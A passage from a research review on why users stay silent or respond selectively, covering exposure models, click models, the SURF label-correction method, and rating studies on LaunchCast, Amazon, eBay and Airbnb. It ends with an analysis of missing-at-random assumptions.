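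One listener in the study mostly played indie rock but had no recorded plays of the two most popular songs in the data, Katy Perry's "Firework" and "Dog Days Are Over" by Florence and the Machine. ExpoMF estimated that the listener had probably come across "Firework" and not wanted it, but had probably missed "Dog Days Are Over". The listener had played "Dog Days Are Over", but the researchers had held that data back for testing.

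Across four datasets, the gains were small over the standard method of the time, which gives every unclicked item the same low weight. Recall in the top 20 recommendations (roughly, the share of a user's held-back items that appear there) rose from 12.8% to 13.9% for bookmarks of scientific papers and from 19.5% to 20.1% for songs. For visits to restaurants and other venues, it fell from 12.2% to 11.8%, but rose to 12.9% once the model also had the venues' locations, from which it could learn which areas each person frequents. The model could then treat a New Yorker's not visiting a restaurant in New York as some evidence of their taste, and not visiting one in Las Vegas as almost none.

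ExpoMF assumes that whether a user comes across an item is unrelated to whether they would like it, beyond what μ captures. A recommender that picks items to suit each user breaks this assumption. Suppose the music service shows the song to 90% of the listeners whom it suits and 10% of the others. Among listeners who have not played the song, those whom it suits are now more likely than the others to have come across it (64% versus 10%), whereas before they were less likely (17% versus 49%).

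Chen, Lin and Xu (2026), in *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity*, also start from the idea that a missing click shows dislike only if the user saw the item. They group users with similar tastes into communities and assume that people have usually come across whatever is popular in their own community. The method therefore treats a popular item that a user has not clicked on as a dislike. On a set of film ratings, choosing the supposed dislikes this way rather than at random raised recall from 0.183 to 0.212 for one graph-based recommender. The gains were smaller and less consistent for recommenders based on matrix factorisation. The method would probably treat "Dog Days Are Over" as a dislike for the indie listener, whereas ExpoMF treated it as a song the listener had missed. Neither study had records of what users had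 seen, so neither could check its guesses about exposure directly.

*Evidence Before Sampling* (Rajpal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses data from about 10,000 customer-support conversations at the software company Intuit, including whether the company offered a customer a product and whether the customer bought it within 30 days. The paper derives rules from customers who received an offer to identify who tends not to buy, such as those with a low account balance and low direct deposits, and then applies the rules to customers who never received one. In held-out data, 94.9% of the customers the rules picked out had not bought the product. That test included only customers who had received an offer, so the figure applies to customers without one only if the company did not choose whom to approach based on signs of interest that the rules miss.

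Records of exposure can also be incomplete. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news recommender, only 11% of 11,440 clicks were on articles in that day's list of recommendations for the reader. Readers evidently found most of the articles they clicked some other way, so a reader may have seen an article that was not on the list. Libraries often have no record of exposure, so *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) concludes that an unopened ebook is not evidence of low demand.

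### Not examined, or not relevant

Search engines record which results they displayed, but not which ones the user looked at. The position-based click model treats the probability of a click as the probability that the user examines a given position times the probability that the result there appeals to them. Suppose 30% of users click the top result and 12% click the one below. The lower result may be just as appealing but examined 40% as often, or examined just as often but 40% as appealing. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) points out that many combinations fit the same clicks equally well, so its model estimates a range of plausible values for each probability instead of a single number. A common correction, weighting clicks by the inverse of the examination probability, requires that probability too.

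Swapping the two results for a random group of users would settle the question. If the result that was on top gets clicks from 12% of users in the lower position, position explains the whole difference. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyse a related model that adds a position score and a relevance score. They prove that swaps must link all positions, either directly or through a chain. Without swaps, the model can still separate the two scores approximately if similar documents appear at different positions. In simulations with a million search sessions and no swaps, a model with a separate relevance score for every document failed, but models that predicted relevance from document features recovered the true effect of position. Models with the wrong form gave biased estimates, and the bias was greater if the search engine already ranked results well.

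These models assume that examination and relevance are separate, which may be wrong. Users may look at the top results because they know that higher-ranked results tend to be more relevant, according to *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026). If so, users ignore the eighth result partly because they expect it to be less relevant. A user may also examine a relevant result and still not click, perhaps because an earlier one was enough. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) calls this relevance saturation.

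### Agreed, or too busy to object

When users only have to act if something is wrong, silence can mean agreement. Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *SURF*, consider workplace systems that sort emails or flag suspicious transactions, where users can correct a wrong label. But busy users leave wrong labels as they are, so a company that takes every silence as agreement may retrain its system on the system's own mistakes.

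Suppose 90% of labels are right, and a user corrects every wrong label except when busy, which is 40% of the time. Of 1,000 labels, the user stays silent about all 900 right ones and about 40 of the 100 wrong ones. A label the user doesn't respond to is therefore right with probability 900/940, or about 96%. If the user is busy 95% of the time, the probability falls to 900/995, or about 90%, barely above the rate for all labels. If ε is the probability that the user is busy, the response rate is r1 = 0 for right labels and r0 = 1 − ε for wrong ones, and silence multiplies the odds that a label is right by 1/ε.

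The log does not record how often a user is busy or how many labels are wrong. A user who corrects 6% of labels may be busy 40% of the time while 10% of the labels are wrong, never busy while 6% are wrong, or busy 90% of the time while 60% are wrong. A second user who sees the same labels can help distinguish these explanations. If this user is equally busy, but at times unrelated to the first user's, they will correct about 60% of the labels the first user corrected under the first explanation, 100% under the second and 10% under the third.

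SURF extends this comparison to many users who can also make mistakes. It builds on a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 to estimate patients' true answers from several imperfect records, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. For each annotator k, the Dawid–Skene model has a table of probabilities πₖ(m | l) that the annotator reports label m when the true label is l. If q(l) is how common label l is, the probability of each possible true label is

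P(l | all reports) ∝ q(l) × π₁(m₁ | l) × π₂(m₂ | l) × …

The method alternates between estimating the true labels from the tables and the tables from the true labels. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if annotators' reports are independent once the true label is known, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes as the model's key assumption. If silence counts as agreement, busy users break this assumption because they all appear to repeat the classifier's label. If ten users receive a wrong label and six are busy, the classifier and the six outvote the four who corrected it.

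SURF gives each user a busyness probability εₖ. If user k's recorded label matches the classifier's, SURF replaces πₖ(m | l) with εₖ + (1 − εₖ) πₖ(m | l), since the user either was busy or actually chose that label. If the user gave a different label, SURF leaves the probability unchanged. The exact probability is smaller by a factor of 1 − εₖ, but this factor is the same for every l and cancels. In each round, SURF also picks the εₖ that makes the user's record most probable. If p is the current estimate of the probability that a label is right, a user stays silent about it with probability εₖ + (1 − εₖ)p and corrects it with probability (1 − εₖ)(1 − p). Users who often stay silent about labels that are probably wrong therefore get a high εₖ.

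Lockhart and colleagues tested SURF by simulation, using the labels of 1,000 images of handwritten digits. They simulated a classifier and 15 users, with error rates of 25%, 50% or 75%, and sent each label to 5, 10 or 15 of the users. They ran each setting ten times and compared SURF with eight other methods. In one setting, the classifier was wrong half the time, five users saw each label, and each user was wrong a quarter of the time. When users were never busy, SURF and Dawid–Skene both recovered every true label. When users were busy 40% of the time, SURF recovered 97%, Dawid–Skene 67%, and majority vote, the best of the other methods, 69%. The test favours SURF because the simulated users were busy at random, as SURF assumes.

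SURF did badly when the users were much less accurate than the classifier. With 15 users per label who were wrong 75% of the time but never busy, it recovered only 58% of the true labels, although the classifier alone was right about 75% of the time. Dawid–Skene recovered all of them because it could learn the fixed pattern in each user's mistakes. Lockhart and colleagues suspect that SURF did badly because it estimated busyness poorly. Its estimate assumes that users who are not busy accept a label exactly when it is right, but inaccurate users reject many right labels.

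SURF also needs several users to see the same label. This is common in a shared inbox, but a chatbot's answer usually goes to one person, so other users' corrections can't show whether that person's silence meant agreement.

### When busyness depends on the outcome

*How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (Auerbach, 2025) matches three causal models of non-response from survey research to MCAR, MAR and MNAR. SURF assumes that a user's busyness is unrelated to whether the label is right.

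Anything that affects both label accuracy and how busy users are can break this assumption. Suppose a fraud team has hectic days one-fifth of the time. On quiet days 95% of the labels are right and users are busy 20% of the time, while on hectic days 70% are right and users are busy 90% of the time. Overall, 90% of the labels are right and users are busy 34% of the time. If accuracy and busyness were independent, 3.6% of the labels that users leave alone would be wrong. The true figure is 6.4%, because mistakes are more common on the days when users are more often too busy to correct them. SURF estimates busyness from missed corrections, so it could get the 34% average right, but it would apply that average to every day. On hectic days, 28% of the labels that users leave alone are wrong. Analysing hectic and quiet days separately would solve the problem if someone had recorded which days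 were hectic.

No such record helps if the bad outcome itself causes the silence. Participants in *Feedback by Design* sometimes recognised a problem with a chatbot's answer but couldn't put it into words. Traverse, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, found that satisfied users of a large recommender system were more likely to answer its surveys. Silence can also be a recognised way of expressing disapproval. In a scenario from *KWBench* (2026), a test of language models on office tasks, three of a job candidate's referees give positive references and two do not reply. A candidate who says the two are "just busy" is probably wrong, because giving a reference takes five minutes and professional etiquette discourages negative ones.

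Some systems avoid the problem by not learning from silence. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, retrained a small shopping agent every night on the attempts that a separate model judged successful based on simulated users' reactions. The judging model marked silence, vague remarks and unexplained departures as unclear, and these were excluded from training. An earlier version treated polite remarks from users who had given up as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed. Even sincere thanks misled the agent in a customer-service test where the simulated customers could not see whether it had completed their request. Of the attempts it learned from, 80% were failures for which the customer had thanked it.

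When each person answers at most once, the timing of their answers can help to separate the causes. In 2022 about a third of 1.7 million US federal employees answered a survey about their workplace, and 31% of respondents were not satisfied with their organisation. Weighting by characteristics such as agency and age raised the figure to 34%. Over the six weeks of the survey, the dissatisfied share of each day's respondents fell from about 35% to 27%. This would happen if dissatisfied employees responded faster throughout, leaving fewer of them to respond later. Auerbach found that the daily figures fit a true dissatisfied share of 20% if dissatisfied employees were consistently about twice as likely as the others to respond on any day. The figures also fit a true share of 34% if dissatisfied employees were as likely as the others to respond at first but only about half as likely by the end.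 Auerbach prefers the first explanation because it is simpler. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) similarly uses repeated attempts to contact people. If those who respond only after several attempts report voting at a different rate from those who respond at once, then whether people voted probably affects whether they respond.

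## Evidence that users' responses depend on the outcome

To find out whether users' responses depend on the outcome, researchers have tried to learn what silent users think. They have asked people in which cases they leave a rating, collected ratings for randomly chosen items, compared two people's reports on the same sale, and paid people to respond when they would otherwise have stayed silent.

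### Chosen songs and random songs

LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service, let listeners rate the current song from one to five and used the ratings to decide what to play next. In August and September 2006, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues recruited 35,786 of its US users through a link in the player for *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2007). Most of the results concern the 5,400 who had already rated at least ten of the songs in the study. A survey asked them how their feelings about a song affect how often they rate it.

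| Feeling about the song | Rate it very often | Rate it often | Rate it infrequently or very infrequently | Never rate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 77.6% | 12.5% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Don't like | 64.2% | 22.5% | 8.6% | 4.7% |
| Neutral | 36.5% | 26.8% | 34.3% | 2.3% |
| Like | 72.6% | 25.3% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Love | 93.9% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Listeners are most likely to rate songs they love, less likely to rate songs they hate, and least likely to rate songs they feel neutral about. When asked, 64.85% said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. The percentages in the table are probably too high for ordinary listeners, since the participants had rated songs before and had volunteered for a study about rating. The differences between the rows are more informative, but they don't show how much listeners vary. Most of the sample rate songs they hate very often, but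 6.8% never do.

The second part of the study used ratings instead of self-reports. Each of 5,400 listeners received ten songs picked at random from a pool of 1,000, with a thirty-second clip of each, and rated them. Marlin and colleagues compared these ratings with the ones the same people had already given to songs in the pool during normal use. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs. The researchers describe one song's two rating distributions as "qualitatively quite different", and for half of the songs the gap was at least as wide. The survey page apparently had not made people harsher, since in the roughly 1,700 cases where someone rated the same song in both settings, the two ratings agreed well.

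Marlin and colleagues point out that ratings of chosen songs could differ from ratings of random songs even if the labels were missing at random (MAR). Suppose the service plays more jazz to listeners who have rated jazz highly, and everyone rates whatever comes on. Jazz fans will then supply many high ratings for jazz, making the pooled ratings higher than those for random songs, but the labels are MAR given the earlier ratings, which explain what each listener heard. The survey helps address this possibility because it asked about songs people had already heard, where only the decision to rate was left. Marlin and colleagues consider the survey and the rating gap together compelling evidence against MAR. A model that gave each rating value its own chance of being observed also predicted the random ratings better than one that assumed MAR.

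### The J-shaped curve

Volunteered ratings tend to be high on other services too. About 90% of YouTube ratings were the maximum of five stars, according to Marlin, Zemel and colleagues in *Recommender Systems* (2011). One explanation is that people like most of what they rate. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang tested this in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?* (2007), using about 4.25 million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos from 2005. In each category, 72% to 78% of reviews gave four or five stars. Reviews of a typical product had a large peak at five stars, a smaller one at one star and few in between, forming a J shape. A statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution for 90% of products with at least 20 reviews.

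The researchers then gave one randomly chosen music CD to 66 students and asked them all to review it. Sixty did, and their ratings formed a bell curve around 3.12 stars, with 3% at five stars and 7% at one star. On Amazon, the same CD averaged 3.54 stars, with almost half of its reviews at five stars and 17% at one star.

Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to two kinds of selection. In purchasing bias, people who expect to dislike a product don't buy it, so they don't review it, which raises the average rating. In under-reporting bias, buyers with strong opinions write reviews to "brag or moan", while buyers with moderate opinions tend not to, so few ratings fall in the middle. The students chose neither the CD nor whether to review it, so the experiment can't measure the two biases separately. It also used only one CD, and the students' tastes may differ from those of Amazon's customers.

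The paper's model shows how the two biases interact. A consumer buys a product if they think it is worth at least its price, and then reviews it only if their opinion is below a low cut-off or above a high one. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve, everyone buys, and people review only when their opinion is more than one standard deviation from the average. The average review then matches the average opinion, because the positive and negative reviews balance. Now suppose the price deters the 7% of people whose opinions are more than 1.5 standard deviations below average. This removes over two-fifths of the negative reviews and none of the positive ones, so the average review rises by half a standard deviation. Deterring so few buyers has a large effect because few people write reviews, and everyone the price deters would have written one.

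### Silent traders on eBay

*The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) studied 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins from 2002, when the buyer and seller could each leave a positive, neutral or negative comment about the other. Buyers commented on 67.8% of the auctions and sellers on 77.5%. About 99% of the comments from each group were positive, although internet auctions accounted for 16% of the consumer fraud complaints that the US Federal Trade Commission received in 2004.

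The researchers compared the feedback from the two sides of each auction to estimate how many silent traders were unhappy. Suppose, for simplicity, that an auction always goes well for both people or badly for both, and that each decides independently whether to comment. If sellers complain in 100 auctions and the buyers in 5 of these also complain, unhappy buyers complain 5% of the time. If buyers complain in 40 auctions in all, then about 800 auctions must have gone badly.

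A sale can please one trader and disappoint the other, so the model has an unknown probability for each of nine combinations of outcomes (good, mediocre or bad for the buyer, and the same for the seller). It also has six unknown probabilities of commenting, one for each outcome on each side. The log contains the frequencies of 16 patterns of comment and silence. Dellarocas and Wood prove that these frequencies do not determine the unknowns without further assumptions, however large the sample. It is enough to assume that each outcome corresponds to one type of comment (good to positive, mediocre to neutral, bad to negative) and that traders either comment honestly or stay silent.

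| Buyer's outcome | Estimated share of auctions | Estimated chance that the buyer comments |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 81.5% | 82% |
| Mediocre | 17.4% | 1.7% |
| Bad | 1.1% | 41% |

Dissatisfied buyers comment about 4% of the time, averaged over mediocre and bad outcomes, so the response ratio κ is about 0.05. Satisfied buyers are thus about 20 times as likely to comment as dissatisfied ones, whereas in the running example dissatisfied users were 5 times as likely to respond. The estimated comment rate after bad outcomes is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 22% to 77%. In a second version of the model, which also uses the timing of comments, an estimated 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied.

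The model's estimates depend heavily on the assumption that traders comment honestly. If a mildly disappointed buyer posts a positive comment out of politeness, the model counts a good outcome and overestimates satisfaction. Dellarocas and Wood defend the assumption by arguing that most traders deal with each other only once and so gain nothing by lying. But they also find that traders return favours, which suggests that some would gain. The model also assumes that both sides experience an outcome, which fits some cases poorly. Four-fifths of sellers' negative comments concerned buyers who never paid, and a buyer who backed out had no coin to judge.

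A platform can also use silence without such a model. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), who also studied eBay, divided a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, including those without a rating. Across all the coin auctions, this lowers the score from 99% (34,260 positive comments out of 34,614 comments) to 67% (34,260 out of 51,062 transactions). They tested the measure in an experiment that moved sellers with good scores up in some buyers' search results, and these buyers were more likely to return to eBay. The measure treats every silence as equally bad, which is unfair to sellers whose buyers rarely leave ratings even when satisfied. Dellarocas and Wood found that buyers were less willing to comment on sellers with long records, whatever the outcome, so the score would penalise experienced sellers somewhat.

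Selective ratings can still help buyers choose. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of biased rating to eBay's internal data and a survey. They estimate that after 25 transactions a buyer has a better than 95% chance of correctly identifying the seller's type. Buyers only need to tell good sellers from bad ones, which is easier than estimating how satisfied a seller's customers are.

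### Paying guests to review

Between April 2014 and May 2016, the home-rental company Airbnb ran an experiment that directly shows what some silent users think. It covered homes that had hosted guests but had no reviews yet. If a guest had not written a review about eight or nine days after leaving, Airbnb emailed them a reminder. For a random half of the homes, the email also offered a $25 coupon in exchange for a review. Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, analysed the results for 654,868 homes.

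The coupon raised the share of guests who left a review from 24.2% to 37.0%, and the average rating fell from 4.48 to 4.41. The fall looks small because the average still includes reviews from guests who would have left one anyway. Subtracting those reviews isolates the ones the coupon brought in.

| Rating | Share of reviews without the coupon | Share of the additional reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 62.9% | 49% |
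| 4 stars | 27.7% | 36% |
| 3 stars | 5.8% | 11% |
| 2 stars | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| 1 star | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Average | 4.48 | 4.28 |

The additional reviewers were less enthusiastic but no more likely to be furious, which fits the idea that people with moderate opinions don't bother to write. The subtraction assumes that the coupon did not change what the other guests wrote. Reviews written for a coupon followed worse stays than other reviews with the same number of stars, so the extra guests may have been even less satisfied than their ratings indicate. Fradkin and Holtz found no sign that these guests were harsher judges in general, since they had given five stars on earlier trips about as often as the other reviewers.

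Even with the coupon, 63% of guests did not leave a review, and they were more likely to have complained to Airbnb during their stay than those who did. The experiment therefore probably understates how much silent guests differ from reviewers. Guests who accepted the offer also tended to be on shorter and cheaper trips, since $25 matters more to someone on a tight budget.

Better feedback brought the homes in the coupon group no measurable gain in nights booked or revenue over the following 120 days. Most homes soon received a review anyway, and the median wait for the first one was only six days longer without the coupon. Airbnb also displayed an average rating only after three reviews and rounded it to the nearest half star, so one lukewarm review rarely changed what the next guest saw.

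### Effort, anger, gratitude and fear

These studies use different evidence for why people respond. The Airbnb experiment randomly varied the reward for reviewing, so it shows that the guests who took the coupon had been put off by the time or trouble. Hu and colleagues asked their students how likely they would be to post their review on Amazon and how passionate they felt about it, and found a correlation of 0.62. That supports the idea that effort silences people with mild opinions, although the students only imagined posting the review. Past research reviewed in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* suggests that people are more willing to give explicit feedback on entertainment than on complex work. This might explain part of the difference between LaunchCast's keen raters and the 0.6% of turns that developers rated at Google.

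eBay's data don't measure anger directly, but very dissatisfied buyers commented about 24 times as often as mildly dissatisfied ones, and the comments suggest that the severity of the problem was the reason. Goods that never arrived accounted for 40% of buyers' negative comments but only 7% of neutral ones, while half of the neutral comments were about quality. Dissatisfied buyers were also much more willing to post a negative comment about a seller who already had some. Dellarocas and Wood tentatively suggest that traders comment more on newcomers because a comment helps other people more when a seller has few.

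They inferred gratitude and fear from the order of comments. On eBay each side could comment only once, and the other could read the comment immediately. After the seller had left a positive comment, satisfied buyers who had not yet commented did so at 3.3 times the earlier rate, and mildly dissatisfied buyers at 0.37 times, which looks like returning a favour. But very dissatisfied buyers commented at 2.5 times the earlier rate, probably because the seller could no longer retaliate. Buyers had some reason to fear retaliation, because dissatisfied sellers commented at 5.3 times the earlier rate after a negative comment from the buyer and at a quarter of the earlier rate after a positive one.

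Nobody asked these traders about their motives, and sellers who comment first may differ from those who wait. Rule changes provide better evidence because they remove the motive and leave other conditions unchanged. Saeedi found that the overall quality of eBay's marketplace improved after eBay stopped sellers from retaliating against buyers who gave them negative feedback. In 2014 Airbnb began hiding host and guest reviews until both had been written or 14 days had passed, so neither side could respond to the other's review in its own. *The determinants of online review informativeness* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2017) analysed the experiment that introduced this change. Fradkin and Holtz cite this work among the evidence that reciprocity and retaliation make ratings too positive.

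### Responding to steer the algorithm

LaunchCast listeners had no seller to thank or fear, but Marlin and colleagues suggest that they rated songs because ratings were their only control over what the station played. Listeners had good reason to rate songs they loved or hated, so that they would hear them more or less often, but no reason to rate songs they felt neutral about. This is an inference from how the service worked, because the survey asked how often people rated songs, not why.

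Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested the motive itself. They first describe a naive user, who reacts to each item in whatever way is most enjoyable at the time. A strategic user instead chooses a policy π, a rule for how to react to each recommendation, that makes the total enjoyment over T recommendations as large as possible:

π = argmax E[U(B₁, Z₁) + U(B₂, Z₂) + … + U(B_T, Z_T)]

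Here Z is a recommendation, B is the user's behaviour in response to it, and U is the user's enjoyment. The expectation E depends on the user's beliefs about how the algorithm turns current behaviour into future recommendations. If T is 1, the strategic user behaves exactly like the naive one. In terms of Luce's rule, the utility of responding includes the value of better recommendations later.

The researchers built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it for two listening sessions. They told half that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that their behaviour would help the researchers learn about people's tastes. Before the second session, each participant read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of how the algorithm learned. Those who read that it learned mainly from likes and dislikes used these buttons 1.9 times as much as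 those who read that it learned mainly from listening time. The promise of recommendations also changed almost every behaviour the researchers measured. This makes it unlikely that people were merely doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, because the wish to please would apply with or without the promise. The effects appeared even among older participants, whom one might expect to be less aware of algorithms.

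Participants here learned how the algorithm worked from a paragraph of text, which real platforms seldom provide. But nearly half said afterwards that they adapt their behaviour on the services they normally use. Some browse in private mode or keep separate accounts for different moods, and some ignore content they like so that the service won't recommend too much of it. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* interviewed 34 users of Chinese social media and found that they mainly used buttons such as "Not interested" to remove unsuitable content and make recommendations more relevant, but deliberately skipped, clicked and searched to get more variety.

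Some users also interact with content, or avoid it, to influence what other people see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) reports a survey of 100 people in which 32 had done this. One had ignored an item in the hope that the platform would show it to fewer people.

These habits make silence hard to interpret, because users may ignore a guilty-pleasure song they like or a post they dislike and want to bury. Both habits depend on what users believe about the algorithm, so a response model estimated under one algorithm may fail under the next, even if tastes stay the same. For example, if a company announced that likes now count for more, it would probably receive more of them even if its recommendations were no better.

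### Where the direction reverses

Whether satisfied or dissatisfied people respond more seems to depend largely on what a response gets them.

| Setting | Who responds more | Likely reason | Basis for the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay coin auctions | Satisfied traders; very dissatisfied ones more than mildly dissatisfied ones | Returning favours, fear of retaliation, anger | Inferred from the pattern and timing of comments |
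| Airbnb stays | Guests with very good stays | Writing takes effort | Randomised coupon |
| Amazon products | Buyers with strong opinions | Bragging or moaning is worth the effort | Students' stated willingness to post |
| LaunchCast songs | Listeners who love a song, then those who hate it | Steering the station | Inferred from how the service worked |
| Experimental music player | People who think ratings count | Steering recommendations | Randomised descriptions and promises |
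| Coding assistant, follow-up prompts | Dissatisfied developers | A complaint may produce a better answer | Suggested by the researchers |

eBay traders could receive a bad comment in return for a complaint, or praise in return for praise. A developer who complains to a coding assistant risks nothing and may get working code. These incentives could explain the reversal even if eBay's traders and Google's developers were similar people. Surveys also show no single direction. Satisfied people were more likely to answer in the study by Traverse and colleagues, while dissatisfied people may have been more likely to answer in Auerbach's.

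Even within one setting, a single response ratio can mislead if the outcome has only two values. On eBay, "dissatisfied" covers both very dissatisfied buyers, who comment 41% of the time, and other dissatisfied buyers, who comment 1.7% of the time. If very dissatisfied buyers grew from 1.1% to 5% of all buyers while the dissatisfied share stayed at 18.5%, the response ratio κ would triple from 0.05 to 0.15, even though each group commented as often as before. The share of comments that are positive would fall from 98.9% to 96.7%, and an analyst who assumed a constant κ would conclude that the dissatisfied share had risen to about 41%.

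## Missing at random compared with a theory of why users are silent

Studies of silent eBay traders, Airbnb guests and radio listeners used more than volunteered ratings, but most companies have only a log of ratings and silences. Many explanations of silence fit such a log equally well, including missing at random (MAR), which analysts tend to assume by default.

### Two equations and three unknowns

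In the running example, users see 1,000 answers and leave 14 positive and 30 negative ratings. Let q be the true share of good answers, u the rate of positive ratings and d the rate of negative ones. Then, leaving chance variation aside,

u = q × r1 = 1.4%

d = (1 − q) × r0 = 3.0%

The share of silences doesn't provide a third equation, because it is always 1 − u − d. An analyst can therefore pick any q from 1.4% to 97%, set r1 to 1.4% / q and r0 to 3.0% / (1 − q), and reproduce the log exactly. Outside that range, one of the response rates would exceed 100%.

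| Share of good answers (q) | r1 | r0 | What users would be doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 100% | 3.0% | Every satisfied user responds |
| 32% | 4.4% | 4.4% | Quality has no effect on responding (MAR) |
| 70% | 2% | 10% | Dissatisfied users are five times as likely to respond (the truth in this example) |
| 97% | 1.4% | 100% | Every dissatisfied user responds |

All four explanations give the log the same probability, so no statistical test can distinguish between them. *Modeling Differential Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (Little and Gelman, 1997) analysed the same problem for yes-or-no survey questions and showed that the range cannot be narrowed without further assumptions.

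A million answers with the same kind of feedback would give very precise estimates of u and d, but q could still be anywhere from 1.4% to 97%. Splitting the log by topic doesn't narrow the range either. Topic A has 6 positive and 20 negative ratings for 500 answers, so its share of good answers could be anywhere from 1.2% to 96%. In topic B the range is 1.6% to 98%. Averaging the two ranges gives the original one.

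The width of the range equals the share of users who stay silent, here 95.6 percentage points. At the 0.6% response rate in Google's coding assistant, it would be 99.4 points. The surveys that economists use have less missing data, so the range is narrower, but it can still be wide. *Inference with Imputed Data* (Manski, 2022) gives the example of the US family poverty rate in 2001, when 43.6% of interviewed families had missing income data. With no assumption about the missing incomes, the rate could have been from 11.0% to 31.5%. The Census Bureau filled the gaps with the incomes of similar families, which gives 14.6%.

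Calculating even a range for q requires knowing how many users stayed silent. Little and Gelman point out that pollsters often don't know this, because an unanswered phone number may not belong to anyone. The range is then 0% to 100%. Someone reading reviews in an online shop has the same problem if the shop doesn't publish its sales.

### A MAR model for every MNAR model

A MAR model can explain more complicated data too. In *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved that for any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data, one can construct a MAR model that fits the observed data exactly as well.

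The analyst first fits the MNAR model. Suppose the estimates match the true values in the running example, q = 70%, r1 = 2% and r0 = 10%.

The second step is to rewrite the fitted model as a product of three factors:

P(who responds) × P(observed values | who responds) × P(missing values | observed values, who responds)

In the example, the three factors are the share of users who respond (4.4%), the share of those who respond that give a positive rating (32%), and the share of silent users who received a good answer (72%). The first two figures can be checked against the log, but the third comes entirely from the model's assumptions.

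The third step is to replace the last factor with the one that MAR requires. Molenberghs and colleagues prove that data are MAR exactly when the missing values, given the observed ones, have the same distribution regardless of who responds. For a single rating under MAR, silent users received good answers as often as raters did. So the analyst changes the share of silent users with good answers from 72% to 32%, which gives 304 good answers and 652 bad ones among the 956 silent users, instead of 686 and 270.

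The last step is to check that the replacement leaves the fit unchanged and is the only one possible. The third factor is a probability distribution over the missing values, so it sums to 1 whatever its shape, and replacing it does not change the probability of the observed data. The resulting model has q = 32% and r1 = r0 = 4.4%, as shown in the second row of the table.

All the other rows lead to the same MAR model. *A multifaceted sensitivity analysis of the Slovenian public opinion survey data* (Beunckens, Sotto and colleagues, 2009) describes this as a many-to-one relation. Because the MAR model depends only on what the analyst observed, it doesn't show which explanation the analyst started with.

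The two models fit the log equally well but can lead to different conclusions, and here they disagree about 382 of the 956 silent users. The equal fit doesn't make MAR more probable than its rivals. An analyst can still reject MAR within a narrower family of models. If the analyst assumes that r1 and r0 are the same in both topics, for example, only q = 70% fits the ratings by topic, and a large enough log rules out MAR. But that result depends on the assumption, which cannot be tested with the log. Molenberghs and colleagues add that the MAR counterpart usually belongs to no standard family of models, so an analyst would seldom arrive at it without the theorem.

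### What the data can rule out

Statisticians call a variable self-censoring if its value affects whether it is missing. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, by Mohan and Pearl, gives the example of a survey in which the very rich and the very poor are reluctant to reveal their income. No amount of such data is enough to recover the true distribution of incomes. User ratings are self-censoring whenever the response depends on y*. Nabi and Bhattacharya (2022) note in *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* that the assumption of no self-censoring is untestable in many cases. The two equations show why this is so for a single rating, since the MAR row has no self-censoring and fits perfectly.

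If users can leave two ratings, the data can contradict some forms of MAR. Suppose a chatbot asks whether an answer was accurate and whether it was helpful, and some users respond to only one question. Mohan and Pearl define MAR to mean that whether a rating is missing depends only on variables that are never missing, such as the topic. Under that definition, among users who rated accuracy within a topic, those who called the answer inaccurate should be just as likely as the others to rate its helpfulness. If 60% of those who called it inaccurate rate its helpfulness and 20% of the others do, MAR in this sense is false. Equal rates wouldn't confirm MAR, because whether users give each rating could still depend on what that rating would be.

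This does not contradict the theorem of Molenberghs and colleagues, because they use Rubin's weaker definition of MAR. Under that definition, the chance that a user skips the helpfulness question may depend on their accuracy rating if they gave one. A MAR model of this kind can reproduce the 60% and the 20%.

Nabi and Bhattacharya also discuss a model in which the chance that a variable is missing may depend on all the other variables but not on its own value. This model can fit any data, so no data can refute it. The same can be true of a model that assumes the opposite, as a survey in Slovenia shows.

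In December 1990 Slovenians voted on independence from Yugoslavia. A month earlier, the government had asked 2,074 adults whether they favoured independence and whether they would attend the vote. Staying at home would count as a no. About a quarter left at least one question unanswered. The estimated yes vote is 69.4% if every unclear case is treated as a no and 90.5% if every unclear case is treated as a yes. Beunckens and colleagues fitted nine models of why people did not answer, and four of the MNAR models matched the observed answers perfectly.

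| What affects whether people skip a question | Estimated yes vote |
|---|---|
| Their answer to that same question (self-censoring) | 74.1% |
| Their answer to one of the two questions, which affects both gaps | 76.4% or 81.9%, depending on the question |
| Their answer to the other question (no self-censoring) | 86.7% |
| MAR counterpart of all four models | 89.2% |

The four models are four theories of silence, and the survey could not say which was right.

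### Varying the response ratio

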